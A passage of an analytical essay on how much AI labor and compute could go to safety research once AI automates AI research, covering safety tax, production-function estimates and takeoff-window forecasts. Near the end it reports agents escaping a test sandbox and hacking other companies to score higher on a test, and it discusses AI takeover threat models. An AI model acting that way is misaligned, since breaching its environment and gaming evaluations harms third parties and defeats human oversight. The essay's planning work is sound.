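With no lead, the share stays at 9 percent. A one-month lead allows about 22 percent, three months 42 percent, and nine months 70 percent. The real shares could be smaller, because the formula ignores that slower progress now also means weaker AI researchers later. Cotra expects the leading few companies to be within a month of one another when crunch time begins. The gaps might widen after that, since growth is faster at each stage and the leader gets there first.

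A developer's lead limits only how much computing power it can move from its own research to safety. Gan points out that the computing power can also come from customers, in which case the developer loses revenue and service quality but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In Gan's model, the better source depends on how much customers would gain from the finished AI. If they would gain a lot, customers should supply the computing power, because delay would do more harm. Below a certain threshold, research should supply some of it as well. At the baseline budget, doing safety work early with computing power taken from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Those numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. The point about customers is more reliable,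 and it means a developer with no lead can still raise its safety share.

The share depends as much on willingness to do safety work as on having room for it. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research sorted the possibilities into Plans A to D, by how much political will exists to deal with misaligned AI, and estimated the lead time available for safety work under each.

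| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time to spend on safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which treats a longer lead for US companies as a top security priority | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which will spend much of its lead | 1 to 9 months, probably toward the low end |
| D | A small group of employees inside a company that is not very concerned | Almost none |

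For the safety share, the important distinction is between Plans C and D. Under Plan C, the formula above gives a share between 22 and 70 percent. Under Plan D, a company may have the same lead but use almost none of it for safety, and the total resembles Cotra's 100 workers in 100,000. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes advice for a responsible company in Plan C, including how its choices should change if circumstances turn out differently. Plan D calls for different advice, since the few people who care about safety have to choose measures that need few resources and that colleagues will tolerate.

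Developers' statements fall somewhere between the two. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company would pause completely only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

If a rule bound all rivals at once, a company's safety share would depend less on its lead. Gan cites an AI Futures Project proposal for minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. Cotra thinks a private agreement among companies would probably run into antitrust law, and that a legal minimum would need a definition of safety research and inspectors expert enough to apply it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) addresses the inspection problem. Each company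 would log all its computing work, with details such as chip-hours, who ran it and on which model, and would sort the log into work that makes AI stronger and everything else. In the paper's example, research that makes AI stronger falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's computing power.

Under Gan's square-root rule, that cut would slow progress to about 55 percent of its former pace and stretch a 12-month window to almost 22 months. Few companies could accept that delay on their own. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not catch a determined cheater, but they think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing power, the audits could confirm a cut from 66 to 20 percent but would be far too imprecise to confirm that a company used 6 percent for safety.

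### How large a share would be enough

Owen Cotton-Barratt approaches the question through the "safety tax", the extra investment needed to make a technology safe, on top of the cost of building it. The tax depends on how powerful the technology is, how confident people want to be that it is safe, and what discoveries are possible in the field. People can influence the tax for AI. It falls if they automate safety research quickly compared with research on stronger AI, and rises if they do the reverse.

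Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to rise as AI gets stronger, peak with mildly to moderately superintelligent AI, and then fall. It starts low because systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build an independent base of power, and developers looking for a hostile system in their own laboratories would have a good chance of finding it. The tax should be low again for strong superintelligence, because by then earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment.

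That middle period is also when research on stronger AI is most likely to get far ahead of research on safety. Until AI passes human level, no field can get very far ahead of the others. Much later, AI can probably automate every kind of research, and the balance depends on where people direct it. In the middle, AI might be superhuman at some fields and mediocre at others, and research on stronger AI has an early advantage because its progress is easier to measure. Safety could get ahead instead if it turned out to be easier to automate. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture. One doubt is about the fall at the end, which depends partly on strong AI being good at philosophical judgment. A reader who questioned Cotton-Barratt about this put the chance that strong AI would be good at it by default at only 30 or 40 percent, even if AI tries to do what its developers want.

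The tax translates into a share of AI labor with one adjustment, for how useful AI is in each kind of research:

r = tax × (AI's usefulness in making AI stronger ÷ its usefulness in safety research)

safety share needed = r ÷ (1 + r)

Here the tax is the amount of useful safety work needed for each unit of useful work on stronger AI, and the ratio in the first line accounts separately for how well AI does each kind. Suppose the tax is one tenth, which is only an example, since no one knows the real figure. If AI is equally good at both kinds of work, safety needs 9 percent of the labor. If AI is three times as useful for making AI stronger as it is for safety, safety needs 23 percent, and if it is ten times as useful, 50 percent. The tax and the gap in usefulness may both be largest at the peak, so there is reason to doubt that a share that is adequate early in the window will be adequate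 then.

One response is a rule that depends on the level of risk. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes that when automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold, policy encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities into safety research or wider use of AI. A fixed share is simpler, and Gan finds that committing to one before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, except when the safety work also makes AI stronger. Gan's case for working early can be consistent with Cotton-Barratt's late peak, because research meant to protect people at the peak has to be finished before it. Cotton-Barratt adds that safety work on the first human-level systems cannot wait either, since their risks come first.

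### Labor bought from outside

Philanthropic funders, as well as developers, could supply AI labor for safety research. When Cotra spoke, more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid people's salaries. Cotra suggested that within a few years most of it might buy AI labor, either through developers' paid services or by running AI on rented chips. The funder could hold billions of dollars for crunch time and then spend them very quickly.

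The sums could matter if developers do little safety research. Even if AI labor cost ten times as much as in Anthropic's experiment, a billion dollars would buy about 2,300 working years. That is many times what Cotra's 100 safety workers do in a year, but less than half of what 6 percent of the same 100,000 workers would do.

The first obstacle is that a developer may not sell access to its best model. If rivals are far behind, a leading company may keep that model for internal use and release only one good enough to beat the competition. If rivals are close, it needs the revenue, and investors will push it to sell. A longer lead therefore gives a developer more room to devote a large share of its own AI labor to safety research, but also makes it easier to withhold its best model from outsiders. Cotra expects the market to be fairly open at the start of crunch time and is very unsure about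 what happens after that.

The second obstacle is price, because a developer could use the same chips to train its next model and might value that use very highly during crunch time. Cotra suggests that funders hedge by owning assets that rise with the price of computing power, such as shares in Nvidia. They could also buy chips, rent them out in ordinary times, and switch them to safety research during crunch time. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the leading developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, but it expects that they may capture a much larger share within a few years. A funder that owned chips would still need a deal with a developer to run the best models on them, or would have to use models that anyone can download.

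Some AI developers already let outsiders inspect their systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards, with a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Outsiders would need a different agreement to run thousands of a developer's best agents on their own research agenda, covering computing power and price as well as security.

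A funder also has to be able to decide to spend heavily on AI labor. Cotra described grants at Open Philanthropy that start with a fairly junior employee and pass through two to four layers of approval, a process that nobody would trust with a billion-dollar purchase of AI labor. A funder whose own work AI had largely taken over would find the decision easier, because its staff would have seen what AI can do. The decision is harder if AI is excellent at a few kinds of technical research but still poor at grantmaking, because the funder's own experience then gives it little reason to trust what it is buying. Cotra advised funders to prepare by repeatedly testing how much of each grantee's work AI can do, tracking what fraction of grant money pays for AI, and moving money toward fields that AI turns out to be good at, such as mathematics.

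## How added labor turns into research progress

If a developer's safety workforce grew a hundredfold, its safety research would speed up less than a hundredfold, and perhaps very little. Economists estimate the gain with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. In models of AI research, the two inputs are research labor and computing power for experiments.

### The production function

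Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula in two parts. One combines labor and computing power into a single quantity, research effort:

F = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The other turns effort into progress:

pace of progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | Computing power for experiments |
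| L | Research labor, human and AI together |
| F | Research effort |
| γ | Weight on computing power, between 0 and 1; labor gets the rest |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution: how easily more labor makes up for a fixed amount of computing power |
| A | Quality of the algorithms that researchers have found so far |
| φ | Effect of past progress on the next step; below 1, each proportional improvement takes more effort than the last |
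| λ | Penalty for crowding; 1 means no penalty, and lower values mean a heavier one |
| θ | A constant that sets the scale |

When σ is below 1, labor and computing power are complements, and adding labor alone cannot raise F above a ceiling. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is 1, the first formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

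Suppose labor rises 100-fold while computing power stays the same. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a reason to consider a rise of that size: once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at today's pace would by themselves expand the automated workforce 100-fold. Give the two inputs equal weights (γ = 0.5) and set both at 1 to begin with. Then:

- σ = 0.5: F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 2
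- σ = 1: F = 100^0.5 = 10
- σ = 2: F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

In the first case, a tenfold rise in labor gives 1.8 times the effort, and even an unlimited rise gives only 2 times, so labor beyond the tenfold rise adds little.

The weights are equal for convenience. If a company divides its spending between inputs as efficiently as possible, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule and cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. With a labor weight of one third, the three results fall to about 1.5, 4.6 and 16.

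### Estimating the elasticity from company spending

The cleanest way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and see how much each team achieved. Whitfill and Wu instead inferred it from what companies bought. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will shift toward whichever input becomes cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how well one input replaces the other:

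ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

H is the number of human researchers, w is their wage, and r is the price of computing power. If σ is 2 and wages rise 10 percent relative to computing prices, the company has about 21 percent more computing power per researcher.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With that σ, 100 times the labor in the worked case would produce about 35 times the effort.

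They then redefined K, because companies train ever larger models and an experiment that was informative about a 2018 model may reveal little about a 2024 one. In the second version, K is the number of experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the newest models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, 100 times the labor adds nothing.

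Both results come from the same history. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that chips were replacing people. Meanwhile, near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages. If those experiments are the input that matters, companies were paying more for them because labor could not replace them.

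The near-zero estimate is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed, from one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This puts training computing power on both sides of the second regression, so once the regression controls for it, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate then shows that headcount hardly responded to relative prices, which is a much narrower finding than that labor cannot replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data in effect hold the number of frontier experiments constant, and that the estimate could be badly wrong if that number varied. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to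 final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

The high estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing power. They describe the estimates as qualitatively similar, but only the second is below 1. In the worked case, an estimate of 0.89 would give about 7 times the effort, and no amount of added labor could raise effort above about 325 times. Another problem is that a developer may buy chips because it expects to sell more AI services later, in which case its purchases don't show how useful chips are for research today.

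Whitfill and Wu helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. To save money, it suggests running the randomized experiment with AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that existing data and assumptions are too shaky to settle the question.

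### How far other evidence narrows the range

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, people borrowed estimates from other industries, such as one of 0.7 for American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that if σ is about 0.7 and labor and compute have equal weights, AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than today without more chips, even with unlimited superhuman researchers. Estimates from across the economy give ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

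Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the lower ceilings are implausible, for several reasons:

- Studies of factories usually observe the ratio of labor to capital changing about twofold, while a forecast of automated research has to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude.
- The studies count additional workers of the same kind, but AI workers would also become smarter and faster.
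- Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the supply of experiments grows even when the supply of chips does not.
- Manufacturers cannot run a smaller version of a washing machine factory to see what happens, but AI researchers can often learn from small models.

Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would give 6 to 10 times the effort in the worked case of a 100-fold rise in labor. The choice within this range matters much more for a million-fold rise, where an elasticity of 0.83 gives about 25 times the effort and an elasticity of 1 gives 1,000 times.

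Greenblatt and Lifland reach a similar view from a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with the same total computing power as today's leaders but far fewer researchers and much less time. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. If so, they should also expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make much more, unless today's staffing happens to be at the exact point where extra labor stops helping.

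That argument is good evidence against a ceiling just above today's pace, but it is less helpful for locating the ceiling, because the balance between labor and computing power can change. A company of slow researchers would have idle chips, whereas researchers at real companies ask for more chips than they get. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who expected computing power for experiments to become a bottleneck if research labor rose 900-fold (30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times faster).

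### The penalty for crowding

The calculation so far has left out λ, which accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work. Because of this duplication, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace. With λ at 0.5, four times the effort produces twice the pace, and 100 times the effort produces ten times the pace. In the worked example, the gains of 2, 10 and 30 shrink to 1.4, 3.2 and 5.5.

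AI forecasters often guess that the penalty λ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and there is little evidence to narrow that range. A single value also can't hold at every scale. If λ is 0.4, a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one average researcher thinking 16 times faster, which is hard to believe of a whole company. The same value implies that a thousand researchers equal a hundred who think 2.5 times faster, which is quite plausible. The penalty is therefore most useful for moderate changes from a known starting point. If a forecaster estimates λ from a period when chips were scarce, the estimate already includes some of the compute bottleneck, so modeling that bottleneck separately would count part of it twice.

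A constant λ also has the odd implication that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because people have to identify, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Trammell proposes that a field can use only so much labor at any moment, and that this limit depends on its tools for dividing work and combining the results. Better tools raise the limit, but making them also takes research.

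It is unclear whether AI copies get in each other's way more or less than people do. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and Trammell thinks this could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies tend to settle on the same ideas, as Anthropic's agents did, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

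Early measurements show the problem in AI agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four agents working in parallel with a single agent on four optimization tasks. On one task the four agents' average best score was 21 percent higher, and on another they gained nothing. Each group eventually reached a plateau, even when its agents could communicate. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents run the later stages of a model's training end to end, and identifies lack of diversity in the agents' ideas as the clearest remaining limit. These results don't give a value for λ, because four agents are far fewer than 100,000 and a score close to its maximum can't rise much however good the researchers are. They do suggest that forecasters shouldn't assume a milder penalty for AI than for people.

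### Serial labor and faster thinking

Some research can't be divided up. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that this kind of work is what limits progress on alignment. He distinguishes parallel work, such as having many people examine the behavior of current systems or the inside of an artificial mind, from serial work, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Soares cites Einstein's general relativity as an example of work that seems to need somebody to spend years rebuilding the foundations. In mathematics and physics, a new generation has often had to grow up with a flawed framework before anyone could see past it.

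In Soares's toy example, alignment needs 25 years of serial work and human-level AI is 26 years away. Someone who brings AI two years closer makes success impossible, even if they also complete 900 researcher-years of parallel work. Soares expects at most a handful of years between the first general AI and the end of the time available. If this is right, most of the labor counted in the earlier sections would go to parallel work, which isn't the bottleneck.

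The main reply is that AI also thinks faster. AI 2027 forecasts that AI will think at 20 times human speed in early 2027, at which 25 years of serial thought would take 15 months, somewhat longer than Cotra's default window. It forecasts nearly 40 times human speed by the end of that year, which would cut the time to about eight months. Running fewer, faster copies would shorten it further.

Faster thinking shortens only the time spent thinking, however, so Amdahl's law applies. If 5 of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments to run or for people to read and judge results, thinking at 20 times human speed cuts the total only to six years. Trammell makes the same point about training runs, where some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner.

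The reply also assumes that AI can do the conceptual work as well as the people Soares has in mind. A model that thinks 40 times faster within a bad framework will mostly explore that framework more thoroughly. A fresh copy has the same training, so starting one is not like raising a new generation. It is therefore easier to estimate how quickly AI could do serial work than whether the results would be good. The 25-year figure was only an illustration.

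### What the size of the human field is worth

Training a safety researcher takes years, and the window may last about a year. The number of human safety researchers will therefore stay close to what it is when the window opens. How much that number matters again depends on whether AI labor adds to human labor or multiplies it.

Suppose a field has 1,000 people and AI labor equivalent to 100,000 researchers. If human and AI labor simply add, another 1,000 people raise the total by about 1 percent. If AI output is only as good as the direction people give it, another 1,000 people could double the total. In this second, multiplicative case, which *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes, experts manage AI workers, and their ability to direct and judge the work limits progress. With 100 AI workers per person, a 40-hour week leaves 24 minutes a week for each worker's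 output.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, offers a model that contains both cases. Research consists of many tasks, AI can do some fraction of them, and people concentrate on the rest. The elasticity in this model is between tasks, and so between human and AI labor, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, a value borrowed from a model of economic growth. If AI can do half of the tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labor raises output to at most 5.9 times what the humans could produce alone. With 100 researcher-equivalents of AI labor for each person, the model gives:

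| Share of tasks that AI can do | Output, relative to humans alone | Gain from a human field 10 percent larger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5.5x | 9.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 68x | about 3 percent |
| 99 percent or more | 101x | 0.1 percent |

AI help is therefore close to multiplicative while people still do a large part of the work, and becomes additive when they do almost none of it. The exact figures deserve little weight, since Tadepalli considers elasticities from 0 to 0.83 and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. But they suggest that having more human researchers helps most early in the window, and in the kinds of safety research that AI is slowest to take over.

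One reader of the *Additive versus Multiplicative* post doubted that expert supervision would be the bottleneck for long. The reader expected the limit to be how powerful a model people dare to use, and so thought the best preparation was work on overseeing AI, such as monitoring its reasoning or checking its proofs. That work would also help every research project at once, whereas expertise in one problem helps only with that problem. The post's author replied that nobody can say how much risk a given model poses without the basic science that the reader wanted to put second. Both expect human work to multiply AI work, but they disagree about which human work does so. This matters for a forecast because 1,000 people who all know how to supervise AI could contribute more than 2,000 who do not.

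Adding people can also do harm. Another commenter observed that AI models mainly helped people who already almost knew the answer, because a model tends to give several convincing wrong answers before a right one. Someone who can't tell which is right may do worse with AI than without it.

### Whether safety research needs fewer experiments

All the estimates of σ come from research that makes AI more capable. Safety research may rely less on experiments, in which case extra labor would help it more. The formula represents this as a larger weight on labor. The table repeats the worked case, with 100 times the labor, the same computing power and no crowding penalty.

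| Weight on labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5x | 4.6x | 16x |
| One half | 2x | 10x | 30x |
| Four fifths | 4.8x | 40x | 67x |

Labor may deserve a larger weight in safety research, because proofs and conceptual arguments need few experiments and much empirical safety work tests or inspects existing models, which takes far less compute than training new ones.

Spending figures are poor evidence of how much computing power safety research needs. A figure as small as Anthropic's 6 percent could mean that safety researchers need few chips or that they can't get them, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. A team short of chips is already limited by computing power, so a hundred times more labor would help it less than the table suggests.

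How much progress added labor produces also depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if they do, research would depend much less on computing power. The best method that Anthropic's agents found on very small models did not measurably help a production model. This is a single case, but it shows how safety research on small models can produce a lot of apparent progress that still needs expensive testing.

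A developer can't quickly acquire five times as many chips for research on stronger AI, but it can give safety research five times its current share. If safety's labor rose 100-fold and its share of research computing power stayed at 6 percent, equal weights would give about 2 times the effort at an elasticity of 0.5, 10 times at an elasticity of 1, and 30 times at an elasticity of 2. Raising the share to 30 percent would increase those multiples to about 9.5, 22, and 37. Moving chips to safety is thus most valuable when labor alone achieves least. By the calculation in the previous section, a lead of a little under two months would be enough to allow a 30 percent share.

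## How long the window lasts

The length of the window determines how many months of work the AI safety workforce can do. No company has fully automated its research yet, so nobody has observed a window. Forecasters estimate how fast AI would improve once it did the research, and how much it would have to improve before people lost control.

### What opens the window and what closes it

The window starts when AI research is almost fully automated and ends when humans lose control. Both changes are gradual, so forecasters mark them with milestones, and the choice of milestones can change the window's measured length by months.

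The earliest the window could plausibly open is with the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People may still choose the experiments at that point. The window could also open later, with the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this roughly where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This later milestone is closer to what Cotra means by crunch time.

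The usual end point is superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch that year to about 18 months. By July their estimate was 75 percent, or 16 months.

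| Window opens with | Window closes with | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 12 months in AI 2027; 16 to 18 at the measured pace |
| Automated Coder | AI that outperforms top human experts | 18 months in Gan's scenario |
| Near-full automation of AI research | Superintelligence that people cannot control | 6, 12 or 18 months in Cotra's examples |

People could also lose control of AI before it is better than they are at everything. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The alignment researcher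 Paul Christiano gave a similar range for a potential AI takeover, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). If control can fail that early, the window might close before AI research is fully automated, and safety research would get only the labor of AI systems that still need a lot of human help.

### When there is no usable window

Cotra's plan can work only if people notice the window approaching and the window lasts at least six months or a year without a deliberate slowdown. In conversation with 80,000 Hours, Cotra mostly assumed 12 months but also mentioned windows of two and six years, so the range of 6 to 18 months is more a set of examples than a confidence interval.

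If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks, people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late. Even a long window would be useless in Cotra's unlucky case, where AI is good only at AI research and can't help with safety. Cotra compares such systems to AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold but has no broad awareness. They might search almost blindly through possible designs until they found one that improved very quickly at a wide range of tasks. The company would know for months beforehand that its research was accelerating.

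Wiblin objected that an AI this narrow isn't very dangerous itself. Cotra answered that the danger comes at the last stage, from the general system that the narrow one discovers. A company might be able to avoid this outcome by directing its AI researchers to make AI better at the skills that safety work needs. But this would use up part of the window, and Cotra expects AI to be weaker at tasks further from machine learning and software engineering.

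Outsiders also have to know that the window has opened. If a leading company doesn't release its best models, others might learn months late that AI is doing the research. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, along with the fraction of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. The second figure is useful because research can't go extremely fast while people still approve everything.

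### Forethought's model of the takeoff

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start the clock when AI can fully automate AI research. They ask how much progress would follow from better software alone, without counting on more chips. Their model has three inputs:

- the initial speedup, or how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research
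- the returns to research, or how much further software improves as more effort goes into it
- the distance to the limits, or how much more efficient software could ever become

The returns largely determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But software that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so:

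time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If *r* is 1, every later doubling also takes three months. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows. If *r* is 2, each takes about 71 percent as long, so the doublings take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on. Added up forever, that series comes to only about ten months. Since software can't double infinitely many times, the model needs a limit. (The formula also ignores the compute bottleneck, which would act like a lower *r*.)

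Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different inputs. The results in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* measure progress in years at the recent pace:

| Progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60 percent | About 40 percent |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20 percent | About 10 percent |

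To turn these odds into a length for the window, a forecaster has to decide how much AI progress closes it. If three years' worth is enough, the window has a 40 percent chance of lasting four months or less, a 20 percent chance of lasting between four months and a year, and a 40 percent chance of lasting longer. If it takes ten years' worth, the chance of a window longer than a year rises to 80 percent. Three years of progress led from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and three more led from ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3. In the model, the same amount of progress would start from AI that already matches the top human experts in AI research.

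Davidson and Houlden say that effective compute, which counts better software as extra chips, has grown about tenfold a year, so six years of progress would multiply it by a million. They cite Greenblatt's estimate that this might mean 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times faster and significantly more capable. In their example, 30,000 AI experts working at 30 times human speed become 30 million working at 120 times human speed.

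The main result also held in two variations, one where companies use some of the software progress to shorten training runs and one where AI takes over research gradually. A commenter objected that the paper did not stress enough how crude the estimate was. The commenter accepted that the function itself was simple, but not the 40-page process for choosing its inputs. The objection seems fair, because the percentages summarize two researchers' judgment about three quantities, and nobody can yet measure the returns to research after full automation.

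### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project's model first forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. Its second phase begins once AI has better judgment than people about which experiments to run (research taste), which speeds up the research that produces the next AI.

The first version set the date of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized this date as far too sensitive to one parameter, which could move it from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, and METR's researcher doubted that anyone could measure time horizons well enough to determine this. METR's simpler model treats engineering and research taste as one skill, so it forecasts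 when automation arrives but not how fast AI improves afterward.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues adopted a method based on how much faster AI makes engineers work. They subtract one from this speedup, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate to the level expected of an Automated Coder. For example, if AI now makes engineers four times as fast, the remainder is three. If the remainder doubles every six months, it would reach 24 after 18 months, and engineers would be 25 times as fast.

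The latest update, from November 10, starts from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, a company makes about 20 months' progress in a year. All of the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

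These forecasts have moved a lot in a year. The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecaster should therefore treat the opening date as uncertain. What the updates imply about the window's length is less clear. They are mostly evidence that AI is already speeding up research more than the group expected, which makes a short window somewhat more likely. But a 1.7-times speedup is still far below what forecasters expect after full automation.

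### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt debated the question with Dwarkesh Patel in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt's median estimate was that once AI roughly matches the top human experts at AI research, it would make four or five years of AI progress in a single year.

The software would have to improve by more than that, because part of normal progress comes from using more chips, and a developer can't get five years' worth of new chips in one year. Greenblatt estimated that training Anthropic's Mythos took a little over a thousand times as much computing power as training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. With today's methods, a model trained with GPT-3's computing power would be about as good as the best models of three years ago. By that estimate, more than six years of better methods produced only about half of the progress since GPT-3. Greenblatt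 concluded that five years of AI progress without the extra chips would take about eight years' worth of progress in methods.

Greenblatt's median dates are around 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats people at every job, yet Greenblatt expects the second milestone to follow the first within about a year. These forecasts are compatible because the gap between two medians can differ from the median gap. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which automation comes in 2029, 2031 or 2032, and AI beats people at every job in 2036, 2032 or 2033 respectively. The median dates are 2031 and 2033, but in two of the three futures the gap is one year. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore easily overestimate the window.

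### The case for slower takeoff

Patel came to the interview skeptical of a fast takeoff, partly because of data. Companies have spent billions of dollars on examples, exercises and grading by human experts, and Patel thinks GPT-3.5 could hardly have become good at coding without them. He argued that an AI company whose researchers were all AI systems would still need people to do this work. Greenblatt replied that developers spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing power as on data. Patel answered that oil is about 1.5 percent of the economy, but the economy would stop without it.

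Patel is right that a small share of spending doesn't make an input unimportant. Greenblatt's better reply was that removing the last couple of doublings in expert data would make little difference to AI's skill at AI research. Developers now know much better which training exercises to build, and AI builds many of them. Patel is running an experiment with Jerry Han, a college student, that should help clarify this. They are training models on 2026 data with the best methods from each year since 2019, and on each year's data with 2026 methods.

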